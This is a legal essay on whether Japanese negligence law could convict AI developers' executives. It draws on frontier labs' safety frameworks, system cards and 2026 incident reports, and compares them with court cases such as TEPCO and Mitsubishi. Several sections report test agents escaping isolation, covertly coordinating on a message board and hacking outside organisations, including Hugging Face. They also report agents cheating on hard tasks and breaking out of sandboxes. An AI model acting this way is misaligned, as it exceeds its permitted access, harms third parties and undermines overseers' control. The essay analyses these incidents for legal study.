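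When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, "directly caused by an AI model". Its current thresholds focus on particular dangers and appear in its *System Card* (9 June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card is a developer's published report on one model's capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted partners.

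Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons of that kind.

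Anthropic also considers misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. It is concerned that a model that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive systems might do something that led to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". That harm is remote from any particular death. A further threshold covers models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

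Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to change many people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also includes an approach to models that might undermine human control. Broadly, a model reaches a misuse threshold if it gives attackers enough extra help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

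It is often unclear how to tell whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Anthropic concedes that it "is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes" the CB-1 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, the blogger thezvi agrees that the model does not cross CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not explained which test results would have changed its conclusion. This criticism is fair, because without that information outsiders cannot tell how close a model came. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research between its risk reports of February and August 2026.

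### OpenAI's findings about Astra

The frameworks become much more specific when a developer applies them to a model it has built. In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of an upcoming model called Astra showed large advances in coding and cyber attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework". It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results and expert assessments that it described as preliminary.

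This was close to a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule that out, even though tests have not shown it. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions, and promised that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model.

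Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke into a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

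OpenAI described two ways these abilities could cause severe harm. Malicious people could use Astra to attack critical systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company noted that unauthorised action is a danger during internal development as well as after release. It did not mention deaths or name a kind of victim, such as a hospital, and it gave no probability for either kind of harm.

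OpenAI did claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection, such as automatic filters and the monitoring of risky accounts, have to deal with the remaining 8.5%. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal protections, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated tests that OpenAI designed itself.

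OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch calls the model "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and repeats the Critical designation. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It kept editing the system card after the launch. On 22 September it added results from updated alignment tests, and on 29 September it added an appendix on a new product (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who wanted to know what OpenAI's executives had read on a given day would need the version from that day.

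### Anthropic's findings about biological weapons

Anthropic's June card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains a more worrying assessment of physical harm, because it covers biological weapons, which kill people directly. Anthropic writes in the summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it can make them significantly more capable. Anthropic also concludes that the model can probably speed up expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success".

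Anthropic nevertheless found that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Its main reason was that the model could not replace most kinds of world-class expert, because it was weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious mistakes. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace such experts in a few areas.

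The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three microbiologist teams beat all three plant disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

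Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and planning a defence for rice is a long way from making a weapon. Anthropic's other tests also used small groups. In a trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. The model helped significantly, but it made arithmetic errors, its first plans were too optimistic, and its invented figures were worded as confidently as real ones.

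Anthropic was not confident that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but as a precaution it chose to "treat" the model as if it had. The protections that followed included automatic filters on dangerous requests and security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic judged that these protections made the risk of catastrophe from known weapons "low but still not negligible".

Anthropic used firmer wording in the 1 September card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, writing that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Three weeks later, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it again wrote only that it would "treat" that model as having them. Anthropic may have meant nothing by the change, but a court would probably distinguish between concluding that a model has a capability and assuming that it does.

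In the June card, Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It added that it did not believe such attackers were prioritizing this. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

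### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that a model's own misaligned actions will lead to catastrophe. In its June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it rated this risk "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series. The card's summary gave the rating as "low" for just over two weeks, until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June to match the body.

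The ratings concern the risk of catastrophe, not how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes the model's level of misaligned behaviour in tests as "low". Misaligned behaviour here covers deception and cooperation with users who want to misuse the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, again rates the risk as "very low". The company reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no worrying new tendencies. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found that it occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to get illegitimate access to a service. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked.

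Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, called the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment "low" and referred to the company's Risk Report of August. That rating is one grade above the "very low" in the Opus 5 card, published weeks earlier. Anthropic defines neither grade as a probability in the card, so nobody can calculate how much higher the risk is at "low" than at "very low".

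Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August divides its argument into numbered claims and attaches a degree of confidence to each. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is present in all situations and that nobody has noticed. If they do, it claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The low overall rating therefore depends heavily on the first judgment. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

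Newer models have made the second limitation more serious. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the new models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

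Outside opinion on the ratings is mostly favourable. thezvi tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold for automated research. In the earlier cards, one test for that threshold was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's own progress. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers close in ability to Mythos 5.2.

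### What the developers reported after real attacks

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Their reports are the most specific of these documents because they describe events that had already happened.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August with the full technical report, attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But they set up an improvised message board and, once online, began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

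They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company found no effect on its customers' data or products.

Much of the report is about why the models behaved this way. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up on such tasks, and training had rewarded some earlier kinds of cheating. Some agents declined to take part, while others continued after noting in their reasoning that the activity was probably unauthorised.

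OpenAI had some warning. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of this activity. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and within days the agents had rebuilt the message board. The company concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

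There is little independent evidence about these weeks. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May and June.

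OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI also thought that better precautions would have helped. Its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, but the company had not run any such monitor on these tests.

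Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card came out. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The intrusions dated back to April and happened during misconfigured evaluations. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

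One of these models, Mythos 5, had received the "very low" rating in June. That rating may still be right, because it concerns catastrophe and these intrusions were far from that. Anthropic's explanation was also milder than OpenAI's. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

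The table lists the main documents, beginning with the most general.

| Document | Harm named | Model named | Route to harm named | Likelihood stated | Safeguards claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | None | None | None | None |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | AI advancing faster than safety measures | Frontier models in general | AI helping to build better AI | Self-improvement "starting to happen" | Proposals for outside evaluators and a slower pace |
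| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement | None | Stronger safeguards at each threshold |
| Anthropic's current thresholds, in the June 2026 card | Catastrophic weapons damage; higher odds of a later global catastrophe | None | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | None | Stronger safeguards at each threshold |
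| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Severe harm | None | Weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | None | Stronger safeguards at each threshold |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Attacks on well-protected systems | Astra | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws; new kinds of attack | "Cannot rule out" the ability | Tighter security, monitoring, a pause in some internal work |
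| OpenAI, 1 September 2026 | Severe cyber harm | Astra | Malicious users; unauthorised actions by the model | Ability found; no probability of harm | Refusals, filters, monitoring, limited access |
| Anthropic, 9 June 2026 | Catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Help for well-resourced teams; theft of the model | "Low", but higher than before and very uncertain | Filters, vetted access, security against theft |
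| Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | Catastrophe from misalignment | Opus 5 | Misaligned actions in high-stakes settings | "Very low" | Monitoring of internal use |
| Anthropic, August 2026, and Anthropic, 22 September 2026 | Catastrophe from misalignment | Mythos 5 and others; Opus 5.5 | Misaligned actions during internal or outside use | "Low" | Monitoring, isolation, security against theft |
| Anthropic's disclosure, 30 July 2026 | Intrusions into three organisations | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Attacks during wrongly configured tests | Had already happened | Test restrictions that failed |
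| OpenAI, 26 August 2026 | Intrusion into Hugging Face; possible loss of control | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents cheating on tests and working together without permission | Intrusion had already happened; no probability for loss of control | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training |

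## Would those documents show a real possibility of harm or only a general fear?

On their own, the general warnings and safety frameworks would almost certainly fall short of what the courts required in the TEPCO case. System cards come closer, because developers use them to report what a particular model did in tests, and incident reports come closest. The best guide to the weight of incident reports is a Supreme Court decision about truck wheels. The court upheld the convictions of two managers although nobody at their company had established why the wheels were coming off.

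Maeda regards the TEPCO prosecution as a borderline case, so evidence only somewhat stronger might be enough to convict.

### A 25% chance of what?

A prosecutor might cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going very badly, which is higher than the 20% in the Long-Term Evaluation. That 20% did not suffice against TEPCO's executives. The courts doubted the reasoning behind it, but did not reject it for being too low. It also covered a long strip of seabed, while TEPCO's own estimate for a wave above 10 metres at the plant was slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year.

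Nobody could narrow down Amodei's 25% estimate in this way, because it has no time limit and isn't about a particular model. It also isn't based on a count of past events, so a court would have even less reason to rely on it than on the Long-Term Evaluation.

The 25% estimate is good evidence of what Amodei believed, and an executive's beliefs are often hard to prove. But a person can sincerely expect a disaster without any idea of how it would happen. The Sapporo test requires that the accused could have foreseen the essential steps leading to the harm, so a general fear of disaster does not satisfy it.

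The same goes for the one-sentence warning about extinction. An executive who signed it can't claim at trial that he never thought of mass death, but that only removes one defence. His position is otherwise like that of the JR West presidents, who knew that trains derail if they go too fast. Maeda writes that if the apprehension theory means a nuclear plant must close whenever any expert mentions the slightest danger, the theory is plainly wrong. That version of the theory would make every release of a frontier model negligent, since hundreds of experts have signed a warning about the whole technology.

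### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This seems similar to the statement that failed to establish foreseeability in the TEPCO case. The Tokyo High Court thought that the Long-Term Evaluation had included the seabed off Fukushima because an earthquake there could not be ruled out, rather than because evidence pointed to one.

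Elsewhere in the same judgment, however, the High Court gave almost the same words a much stronger meaning. The Society of Civil Engineers' method for estimating tsunami heights also required users to consider earthquakes whose future occurrence they could not deny. The judges took this to mean earthquakes that were fairly certain to occur, because the engineers had started from tsunamis that had happened, so the work behind such a phrase matters more than its wording.

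OpenAI based its statement on a few days of preliminary test results and expert assessments. This evidence is limited, but it is positive evidence about the model in question, and the Long-Term Evaluation had no such evidence about the seabed off Fukushima. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra had the ability.

Even then, OpenAI had established what Astra could do, but not how likely it was to cause harm. If seismologists had proved that the seabed off Fukushima could produce a great earthquake, the court would still have asked whether a wave above 10 metres was a real possibility at the plant. Astra's ability could kill people only if someone misused it or the model acted without permission, the safeguards failed, and the attack reached a system on which lives depend. OpenAI gave no probability for any of these steps.

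A safety framework can supply part of what is missing. The framework alone is weak evidence, because the developer wrote it before having a model to apply it to. But OpenAI's framework defined a Critical model as one that could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and defined severe harm to include thousands of deaths. OpenAI then announced that Astra had reached that level, and a prosecutor could use the two documents together.

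The TEPCO prosecution also depended on combining the work of seismologists and engineers, and the High Court objected that the two groups had disagreed about where large tsunamis could start. OpenAI could not make that objection, because it wrote both documents and designed the framework to be used this way. It could still point out that its definition of severe harm includes purely financial harm.

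Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 is better evidence of danger to life, because it concerns biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the model fell just short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, which has a rough parallel in the TEPCO case. Researchers were reconstructing a tsunami of the year 869 from the sand it had left inland. TEPCO had its engineers calculate how high the tsunami from a similar earthquake would be at the plant, and they got about 9 metres. The High Court accepted that this result gave no warning of water above 10 metres.

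A court might likewise accept that a model below the threshold did not require the strongest precautions. But the argument is weaker for AI because Anthropic set the CB-2 threshold itself, whereas the height of the Fukushima site was a physical fact. Anthropic also called its judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones.

### When the developer writes the warning itself

TEPCO's executives had to decide how far to trust an outside forecast about a seabed they could not test. A frontier developer assesses its own product using its own tests, which it can repeat or change, and it can question the staff who ran them. Its executives could hardly complain, as TEPCO's did, that nobody had explained the reasoning to them.

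Outsiders usually know much less. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, an American law article, Rane argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, and that its foreseeability depends largely on how diligently the creators investigate. Rane would base responsibility on what each party knew about the system's tendencies. This fits Japanese law fairly well, since courts there ask what a person in the accused's position could have foreseen. But Rane also argues that creators know to expect unexpected behaviour from AI, and in Japan that knowledge alone would count as mere apprehension.

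Developers have also acted on their warnings. OpenAI stopped some internal work on Astra, and Anthropic put filters and extra security around Mythos 5. An executive who approved expensive measures against a danger will find it hard to testify that he didn't think it was real. Nobody at JR West, by contrast, had treated the curve where the train derailed as more dangerous than the others.

The defence can answer that taking a precaution does not prove belief in the danger. The High Court held that the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division could consider the higher tsunami for the safety recheck without recognising that such a wave might really come. Similarly, Anthropic chose safeguards for Mythos 5 as a precaution, treating the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons, without deciding whether it had. The defence would find it much harder to explain away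 Anthropic's later judgment that Mythos 5.1 had crossed that threshold.

Scientific uncertainty would also help the defence. The preface to the Long-Term Evaluation warned that data on past earthquakes were limited and that the evaluation's figures contained errors, which disaster planners should bear in mind. The court-appointed lawyers objected that the Cabinet Office had asked for the preface for administrative reasons, but the High Court still counted it against the forecast. System cards contain many similar reservations, and defence counsel would emphasise that the groups in Anthropic's trials were small.

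The ratings of "low" and "very low" risk are probably the defence's best evidence. The C grades given to the Long-Term Evaluation described how reliable the forecast was, whereas Anthropic's ratings describe the size of the risk. An executive who read that the company's specialists considered a catastrophe very unlikely had some reason to feel safe, though how good a reason depends on the quality of their argument. In the truck wheel case, the managers also had a reassuring explanation from their own engineers, and the court gave it little weight.

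### Why the court convicted Mitsubishi's managers

On 10 January 2002, the left front wheel came off a large Mitsubishi truck travelling through Yokohama at about 50 kilometres an hour. The wheel hit a 29-year-old woman on the pavement from behind, killing her and slightly injuring two children who were with her. The hub, the metal part that joins the wheel to the axle, had broken through. It was the 40th such fracture in Mitsubishi trucks and buses in just under ten years.

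The prosecution focused on an earlier incident, in June 1999, when a hub broke on a bus carrying passengers along a motorway in Hiroshima Prefecture and the driver barely managed to stop. It was the 16th fracture, and the transport ministry asked Mitsubishi Motors, whose truck and bus division later became Mitsubishi Fuso, to explain it. Two managers in the quality assurance department handled the request, and neither arranged a recall. The Supreme Court (最高裁判所) upheld their convictions for professional negligence on 8 February 2012.

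The more junior man, a group leader, had personally handled two of the earlier fractures, including the first, in 1992, and had heard that others kept occurring. He nevertheless wrote in a draft report to the ministry that there had been no similar failures and that no action was necessary. His superior, the head of the department, knew of several earlier fractures but approved the report without asking for further details.

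Nobody knew for certain why the hubs were breaking. Mitsubishi had investigated the 1992 fracture for a year without reaching a conclusion. When the truck's owner wanted an explanation, the company adopted its design department's theory that poor maintenance had worn the hub down. It gave the same explanation for the later fractures, including one in a hub that had worn down by only 0.05 to 0.10 millimetres. In the managers' favour, a calculation had found that the type of hub involved, the D hub, met the industry association's design standard.

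The Supreme Court held that by 1999 there was clearly reason to fear that the hubs were too weak. Mitsubishi had never confirmed their strength with objective data. The trade called hubs "lifetime" parts because they were expected to outlast the vehicle, yet 16 had broken in about seven years, eight of them D hubs. The company had classed the earlier fractures as liable to cause injury and had hidden them from the ministry. The court dismissed the theory that customers' poor maintenance was solely to blame as a mere hypothesis. It concluded that both managers could have foreseen that another D hub would break and hurt someone.

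In *三菱自工車両車輪脱落事件最高裁決定*, a commentary on the case, Matsumiya (松宮, 2012) points to the managers' resulting duty to order a thorough investigation and, as long as the fear of weakness remained, to start the recall procedure, even without proof of a defect. Matsumiya argues that concrete foreseeability often comes at the end of a process in which a person notices signs of danger and then uses the available expertise to find out more.

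This fear was more specific than the general apprehension that Japanese courts reject. It concerned one part that had failed repeatedly in the same way, and anyone could see that a loose wheel might harm a pedestrian. The decision records no deaths in the first 16 fractures, so near misses can count as evidence that harm was foreseeable.

A well-founded suspicion that the hubs were weak was enough for foreseeability, but the Supreme Court was stricter about causation. The lower court had been willing to convict whether or not weakness had caused the Yokohama accident, because a recall would have replaced the hub in any case. The Supreme Court held that the managers' duty was to prevent fractures caused by weak hubs, so the prosecution had to prove that this hub had broken because it was weak. Later tests helped to settle the point by measuring average stresses of 633 and 720 megapascals during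 turns, above the hub's fatigue limit of 432.

Justice Tahara dissented. He thought the scientific evidence was far too weak and the maintenance theory was the most reasonable explanation. He also pointed out that Mitsubishi later recalled more than 220,000 vehicles with such hubs, so 16 fractures in seven years meant an annual rate of about 1 in 100,000 per vehicle. That is close to TEPCO's estimate for a wave above 10 metres, but the comparison favours the majority because about two hubs broke every year across all the vehicles, and Mitsubishi could be nearly certain that more would follow.

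A previous failure has to be similar enough to the fatal one. JR West's safety director knew of one derailment on another company's line, and the court acquitted him. In 2009, however, the Supreme Court rejected appeals by the managers of an artificial beach. They knew that the sand had repeatedly caved in along one jetty and at the end of another, because broken rubber plates between the concrete blocks had let it wash out. A child then fell into a hole near the middle of the second jetty, which relied on the same kind of plate.

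### Case A: the hospital

Three hypothetical cases show how these decisions might apply to AI. In case A, a developer has published a report that its agents broke into other organisations' computers several times during cyber tests. Its executives then approve more tests of the same kind. An agent escapes the test environment, breaks into a Japanese hospital's network and disables systems that doctors need, and patients die.

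This is the closest of the three to the Mitsubishi case. The company knows that its agents have escaped before, what sort of test they were running and roughly why they escaped. It could not object that nobody foresaw harm to this particular hospital. When a reckless driver killed two people who were riding in the back of his truck without his knowledge, the Supreme Court held that it was enough that he could have foreseen some fatal accident.

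The prosecutor's main difficulty would be showing that an executive could foresee an intrusion causing deaths. A loose wheel is an obvious danger to anyone nearby, whereas the intrusions of 2026 hit technology companies and injured nobody. An executive could say that he foresaw data theft but not the deaths of hospital patients. Whether that defence worked would depend on what else the company had written. If it had itself described attacks on critical systems as a route to severe harm, and knew that its escaped agents did not choose their targets carefully, it seems a fairly short step from foreseeing an intrusion at a software company to foreseeing one at a hospital.

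Repairs made after the earlier intrusions would also matter. Mitsubishi left its D hubs on the road, while OpenAI and Anthropic changed their safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the test environment far less often than Mythos 5 had, but it still did so in more than 50 scenarios. A court would ask whether the executives had good reason to think the problem was solved. It would probably be wary of an explanation that blamed only a badly configured test, much as the court in the Mitsubishi case was wary of the company's theory about badly maintained trucks.

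One difference from Mitsubishi helps the developer in case A. The Supreme Court gave weight to Mitsubishi's having kept the accidents secret, because that left nobody else able to act. A developer that publishes its incidents lets regulators and hospitals take their own precautions, although it will usually still have the only full records of what its agents did.

The developer could also escape liability if the agent got out for an unrelated reason. Suppose the executives should have stopped the tests because agents kept finding holes in the isolation, but it was a saboteur who connected the agent to the hospital. As in the Mitsubishi case, the deaths would have to result from the danger that the executives had a duty to prevent.

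### Case B: the biological attack

In case B, a malicious user gets past a released model's safeguards and uses the model to help carry out a biological attack in Japan that kills people. The developer had published a system card that discussed this danger, but nobody had carried out such an attack with the model's help before.

The documents describe the kind of harm more specifically here than in case A. Anthropic's June card covers weapons that kill, the sort of person who might use them and how the model could help. A prosecutor would not need to link computer damage to death.

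However, there is no series of earlier failures. The prosecutor would be relying on forecasts, as in the TEPCO case, and these forecasts come with a rating of "low" and a list of safeguards. The card's wording on the day of release could matter. If the developer only treats the model as dangerous, its executives are in a position similar to that of TEPCO's deputy head. If the developer concludes that the model has the ability, they can argue only about whether the safeguards would hold.

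Evidence that the safeguards were already failing could change the outcome. If the developer had records of users repeatedly getting dangerous biological help despite its filters, case B would be closer to the Mitsubishi case. A 2010 Tokyo District Court judgment on Paloma gas water heaters, which Matsumiya discusses, gives some support for this. Repair workers had tampered with the heaters, and fumes had poisoned people. The court treated the repeated accidents as one reason the maker had a duty to act, even though other people had made the dangerous changes. The judgment would apply only in part, because a biological attack is a deliberate crime and not a bad repair.

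### Case C: the loss of control

In case C, AI systems around the world escape human control and many people die, some of them in Japan. Developers had described such a disaster only in public statements about AI in general. They had no test result or earlier incident that pointed to it.

A conviction would be very unlikely. The prosecutor's main evidence would be the extinction statement and Amodei's 25% estimate, and an executive could not learn from either which model to hold back or what to look for in it. Maeda notes that Japanese courts adjust how far negligence reaches partly by deciding how specific the foreseen result must be. A court sympathetic to the prosecutor could describe the result broadly, as "deaths caused by AI that humans no longer control", but it would then come close to punishing people for working in an industry whose leaders had admitted they were afraid.

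So the worst of the three catastrophes would be the hardest to prosecute. That result is uncomfortable, but it follows because the test is what the accused could foresee, not how many people died.

The order from A to C could change with the evidence. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". If agents of the same kind later caused a worldwide disaster in a similar way, the prosecutor would have more than general statements, and the case would resemble A. Case A could become weaker than B if the earlier intrusions were trivial, the company had fixed their cause, and the executives on trial had never heard of them.

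### What the company wrote and what each executive knew

A system card is the company's statement, but the defendants would be individuals, and the prosecutor would have to show what each of them knew or could have learned. The TEPCO case is a warning that risk findings may not reach executives. A later probability study estimated the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres at slightly under 1 in 10,000, about ten times the earlier estimate. TEPCO received the report on 28 March 2011, 17 days after the disaster. The Tokyo High Court found no reliable evidence that early results had reached even the staff responsible for tsunami risk, let alone the executives.

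The trial judges in that case had also accepted that senior people in a large company can normally rely on what the responsible department tells them. A chief executive who receives a summary with the words "very low" could make the same argument. His position would be stronger if, like TEPCO's deputy head, he had questioned the staff about their reasons.

The head of Mitsubishi's quality department could not rely on his subordinate in this way. He was responsible for safety and knew that a vital part had broken many times, and the Supreme Court held that he should have demanded a fuller report. Both people convicted in that case were middle managers. At a frontier developer, the nearest equivalents are probably the heads of safety, security and model testing, if they had the power to stop a test or take the question to someone who did.

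Publication makes it harder to plead ignorance, but it does not prove that a particular person read the relevant page. In early July 2026, for example, some of OpenAI's leaders did not understand warning signs that one of its teams had noticed in May. If the intrusion had killed someone that month, those leaders could have argued that the warning never properly reached them. After OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the people running its cyber tests could hardly make that argument about another escape.

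### Why a warning is rarely evidence of intent

An explicit warning would turn executives' negligence into homicide only if they also accepted the deaths, as conditional intent requires. A Supreme Court judgment of 29 January 2021, summarised in a supplement to the casebook *徹底チェック刑法*, indicates how much acceptance requires. The accused had secretly given sleeping drugs to colleagues and to one colleague's husband, and induced them to drive. One person died and four were injured in two crashes.

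The appeal court accepted that the accused had been prepared for the drugged people to die, but not for the oncoming drivers to die. The Supreme Court restored the trial court's finding of conditional intent to kill all five. According to the casebook, the act was highly likely to cause death and the accused knew it.

A developer that publishes a risk assessment and adds safeguards is far from having criminal intent. It has usually rated the danger as low and spent money to reduce it further. Even inadequate safeguards normally suggest that the developer hoped to avoid the harm. A "low" rating therefore helps the defence argue against foreseeability and, more strongly, against intent.

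The safeguards would lose this effect if the executives had switched them off or knew they did not work. The clearest example would be a variation on case A in which an executive learns that agents are already inside a hospital's network and lets the test continue because the results are useful. A prosecutor would then have a serious argument for conditional intent, based almost entirely on the messages the executive read that day rather than on the system card published months earlier.

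## Must the developer foresee how the AI would cause the harm?

In case A, where an escaped agent disables a Japanese hospital's systems, the executives could truthfully say that nobody knew why the agent would enter a hospital's network or which flaw it would use. In case B, the biological attack, they could also say that the attacker, not they, made the choice to kill. Japanese courts often reject the first argument if the accused could have foreseen the broad course of events. The second argument is stronger but does not always succeed.

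### The fire in the Ikoma tunnel

In September 1987 a fire in the Ikoma railway tunnel, near Osaka, killed one passenger and injured dozens. It started in a connector that a qualified installer had fitted to the tunnel's power cables. High voltage in a cable induces a second current nearby, and copper plates on the connector are meant to carry that current to earth. The connector needed plates of two sizes, and the installer left out one of them.

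The induced current leaked into a layer of the connector that was not supposed to carry it. Over a long period it turned part of that layer to carbon, which conducts electricity, and the current kept flowing along this path until a fire broke out. The Osaka District Court acquitted the installer because he could not have foreseen the carbon path, but an appeal court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction on 20 December 2000. It accepted that he could not have foreseen how the carbon would form, but held it sufficient that he could foresee that current flowing for a long time where it did not belong might start a fire.

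The outcome depended on how specifically the judges described the steps between the missing plate and the harm. No installer could have foreseen the full electrical process, though any installer could have foreseen that bad wiring is dangerous. The judges chose a description between these two, and it matches the plate's purpose, which is to stop stray current. A qualified installer knows why stray current is dangerous. The court did not give this match as its reason, but it would explain why that level of detail was right.

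The isolation around a cyber test has a similar purpose. An executive who approves such a test knows that the isolation keeps agents away from other people's computers. Under the Ikoma reasoning, the executive would not have to foresee why or how an agent might escape. The prosecutor would still have to connect the escape to a death.

Hihara's article applies the Ikoma decision to the "black box" of causation. The driver who fell asleep near Yokohama did not know how his car's sensors and brakes might malfunction, but Hihara thinks a court could still find an accident foreseeable. Hihara also quotes from a 2016 Supreme Court case about a methane explosion that killed three employees of a Tokyo hot-spring spa. The designer of the gas pipes had changed the instructions for their drain valves without explaining that staff would now have to drain condensed water.

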